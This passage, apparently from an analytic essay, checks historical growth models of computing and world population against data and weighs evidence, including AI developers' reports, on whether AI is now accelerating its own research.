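Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the question on six series compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee. Information storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation each have two series, one for performance and one for performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, so they run from punched cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and supercomputers. The series include only record-breaking machines, so the researchers did not have to track every product.

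They fitted the power-law family, dy/dt = k y^p, and estimated p from the data. (They use λ for 1 − p, which is unrelated to the duplication parameter.) They also allowed for the tendency of machines above the trend to have neighbours above it, which a simpler test would count as extra evidence. In all six series p was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times had been shrinking and a single exponential did not fit.

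Two other curves fitted about as well as the hyperbola, so its fit is not strong support for Moravec's singularities. One was Kurzweil's double exponential, and the other was two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. Nagy and colleagues scored the curves with a formula that penalises each extra adjustable number. The two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three. Each fitted hyperbola also gives a date at which it reaches infinity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

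A century of data ruled out the simplest curve but did not settle the dispute between Moravec and Kurzweil. The two-piece curve is a problem for both of them because it involves no continuing acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus had found a major break in computing speeds around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. A single break of that kind would produce shrinking doubling times in a long series. But Nagy and colleagues expected the two-piece curve to predict badly, because if one break is allowed, there is no reason to exclude a second.

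More recent figures do not show the acceleration continuing. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the doubling time should have fallen from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the study covered only graphics processors and standard-precision arithmetic, while much of the recent gain for AI has come from chips that work with shorter, less precise numbers.

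The computing used in AI has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows only 1.3-fold a year, so the remaining factor of three or more must come mainly from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. Kurzweil's equations can include this extra growth in N, the spending that grows by itself.

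Price records also give little evidence about why costs fall. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Moore's law, under which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, under which they fall with the amount produced. The two performed almost equally well because production had been growing exponentially, so the cost data could barely distinguish them. The difference matters for every model in the subject because only Wright's law contains a feedback from output to improvement.

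### World population and 13 November 2026

Population is the one case where a published date of infinity has arrived. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three engineers argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead improve its own living conditions and grow faster. Their best fit was

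N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left before the infinity. This corresponds to a growth exponent of 2.01, almost exactly the square law of Solomonoff and Moravec. The infinity fell at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. Thirteen November was von Foerster's birthday, and the choice of day was a joke.

They thought the extrapolation was modest. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the date lay only 4 per cent beyond the end of their data. But that percentage measures only time, while the population extrapolation ran from under three billion to infinity, and they could only assume that the growth rule held at those sizes.

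For three decades the formula did well. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was closer in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Writers give different dates for its failure, partly because some follow the growth rate and others the total. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) relates, when the formula required only 1.6. Real growth then slowed, while the formula needed 2.1 per cent by 1980 and 3.7 by 2000. The rate therefore dropped below the formula during the 1970s, but the total had built up a lead and kept it until about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms still had population ahead of schedule in 1994, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

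After that, the formula's figures quickly rose above the actual population. The formula gives 27 billion people for 2020 and 205 billion for the start of 2026, while the United Nations put the population at about 8.2 billion in 2024. Nothing unusual happened on 13 November 2026, the date on which the formula's population becomes infinite.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling to zero. The line is straight from about 1800 to 2000 and would hit zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from it. He also found that population grew more slowly before about 1700, so the hyperbola does not cover all of history, contrary to what von Foerster and colleagues supposed. He attributes the later speed-up to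 industry and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko then predicts that population will peak in 2030, at 8.23 billion. I would not put much weight on this. He removes the infinity by replacing the time remaining, t_s − t, with √((t_s − t)^2 + τ^2), where τ is now a fixed 32 years. That expression is symmetric about t_s, so the formula produces a peak in 2030 whatever happens to birth rates. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak in the 2080s, at over ten billion.

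### The price of a brain-sized machine

Solomonoff and Kurzweil both made hardware forecasts that can now be checked. Solomonoff's 1985 guess of $10 million for a machine with a brain's computing power, halved every four years, comes to about $10,000 in 2025. Kurzweil's 2001 curve puts the computing power of one human brain at $1,000 in 2023.

Checking the models requires a price for computing power and an estimate of how much the brain has. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, provides a recent price. By Nvidia's figures, it performs about 105 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers and, under favourable conditions, 3,352 trillion with four-bit numbers. The brain's computing power is much less certain. Moravec put it at 10^14 calculations a second in 1998. Joe Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human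 Brain?* (2020), thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Kurzweil used 2 × 10^16, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection.

| Estimate of the brain (calculations per second) | Cost with 32-bit numbers | Cost with four-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | $1,900 | $60 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | $19,000 | $600 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $380,000 | $12,000 |

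These costs cover only the cards and assume launch prices, which shops have often exceeded, and peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

Solomonoff's figure of $10,000 was right if we use Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and roughly right if we use Carlsmith's. With Kurzweil's estimate, it was nearly 40 times too low for 32-bit numbers and close for four-bit ones. Kurzweil's forecast failed on his own estimate, by a factor of 12 at best and 380 at worst. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would shrink either gap by less than half. His forecast could be counted as correct only with someone else's estimate and four-bit numbers.

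Solomonoff did well because two large errors cancelled. First, computing became cheaper far faster than he assumed. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 bought about a million calculations a second in 1985, and by 2025 it bought some 52 trillion with 32-bit numbers. The price halved every 1.6 years instead of every four, and so fell by a factor of about 50 million instead of 1,000. Second, his 1985 price of $10 million for a machine to match the brain was far too low. That sum would have bought only 10 billion calculations a second, and even on Moravec's low estimate of the brain's computing power, the machine would have cost $100 billion. Solomonoff allowed that his figure might be 3 to 10 times too low, but by this reckoning it was at least 10,000 times too low.

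With a halving time of 1.6 years and R still at 0.1, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in under six years instead of eleven. That is probably too short, because part of the faster halving came from a growing research workforce.

Even a correct price would test only the starting point of his model. Evidence on what happens once machines do research has only recently begun to appear.

### The fifteen per cent threshold

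Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback in AI research is now strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

- The returns ratio, which they set at 1.
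- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured this.
- The number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). They put this at 6.5.

The last number comes from the way scores have risen with training computing, on the assumption that better software and more computing are interchangeable.

Raising the index by one point requires improving software efficiency by about 15 per cent (1/6.5). With a returns ratio of 1, efficiency can keep growing at the same rate only if research effort grows just as fast. The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent more research effort per point. If better models supply more than that by themselves, progress speeds up.

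They roughly estimated the actual gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Claude Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

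The numerator is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the estimate of training costs they cite, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by just 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point. If no other input grew, labour would have had to grow nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

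On the other side, the threshold itself moves with the returns ratio, for which the available figures ran from 0.4 to 3.3.

| Returns ratio | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.8 | 9% |
| 3.3 | 5% |

At a ratio of 1.8, the estimate of 9 per cent is already enough. The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If AI had doubled output over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, in their note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, which seems right. It helps organise the question, but the conclusion of "not yet" depends on inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

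### What the developers report

Much of the evidence for stronger feedback comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most detailed figures.

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their value. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, and Anthropic expects that it was also too high. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released these numbers, though the post containing them also urged an industry-wide pause, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

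Tests with a fixed goal show larger gains. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The test is close to the loop in the early mathematical models, in which a machine improves the process that makes machines. But it covers only one program with a clear score, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that such gains may soon run into diminishing returns.

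There is less evidence on choosing what to study. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong direction and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Since Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly, these results are better evidence of the trend between models than of how Claude compares with people.

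In another experiment, groups of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the agents. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

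In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this increase in input as a sign that AI has become more valuable for research, but it also complicates their calibration. If research effort has been growing that much faster, the same progress in software implies a lower returns ratio, which raises the threshold.

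### Trends in capability

If AI were speeding up its own development, measures of capability should eventually show it. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months, and has more recently been doubling about every four.

A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four means that growth over the whole period was faster than exponential. As with the six series on computing, this may reflect a continuing acceleration or a single change to a faster exponential. Anthropic's own examples slightly favour a single change. Its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, so the doubling time rose from 2.7 months in the first year to four in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish much, and the measure may now be of little help, because METR could say only that Mythos Preview reached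 "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of METR's present tasks.

Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern over a longer range of models. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a further change of pace.

By the calibration's figures, the index should rise by about 17 points a year if software efficiency triples and training computing grows 4.5-fold annually. If the claimed fourfold gain in research output had made software progress four times as fast, the rise would be about 38 points. If labour is a third of research effort, it would be about 21. The measured rate is below all three figures, which suggests that the gains engineers report have not yet made progress much faster. It is early to be confident of this, because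 most of the reported gain dates from 2026 and models take months to train and release.

Even a clear acceleration in the record could be the result of growing investment. Computing and research staff have been growing several-fold a year, and investors have paid for most of that growth. Solomonoff held his budget constant, so any acceleration in his model had to come from the machines. Isolating that effect in the record would require subtracting the contribution of the extra chips and people, and the laboratories have not published the spending figures needed to do this.

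Forecasts differ accordingly. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware and software, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, because fully automating the research would not by itself guarantee a further acceleration.
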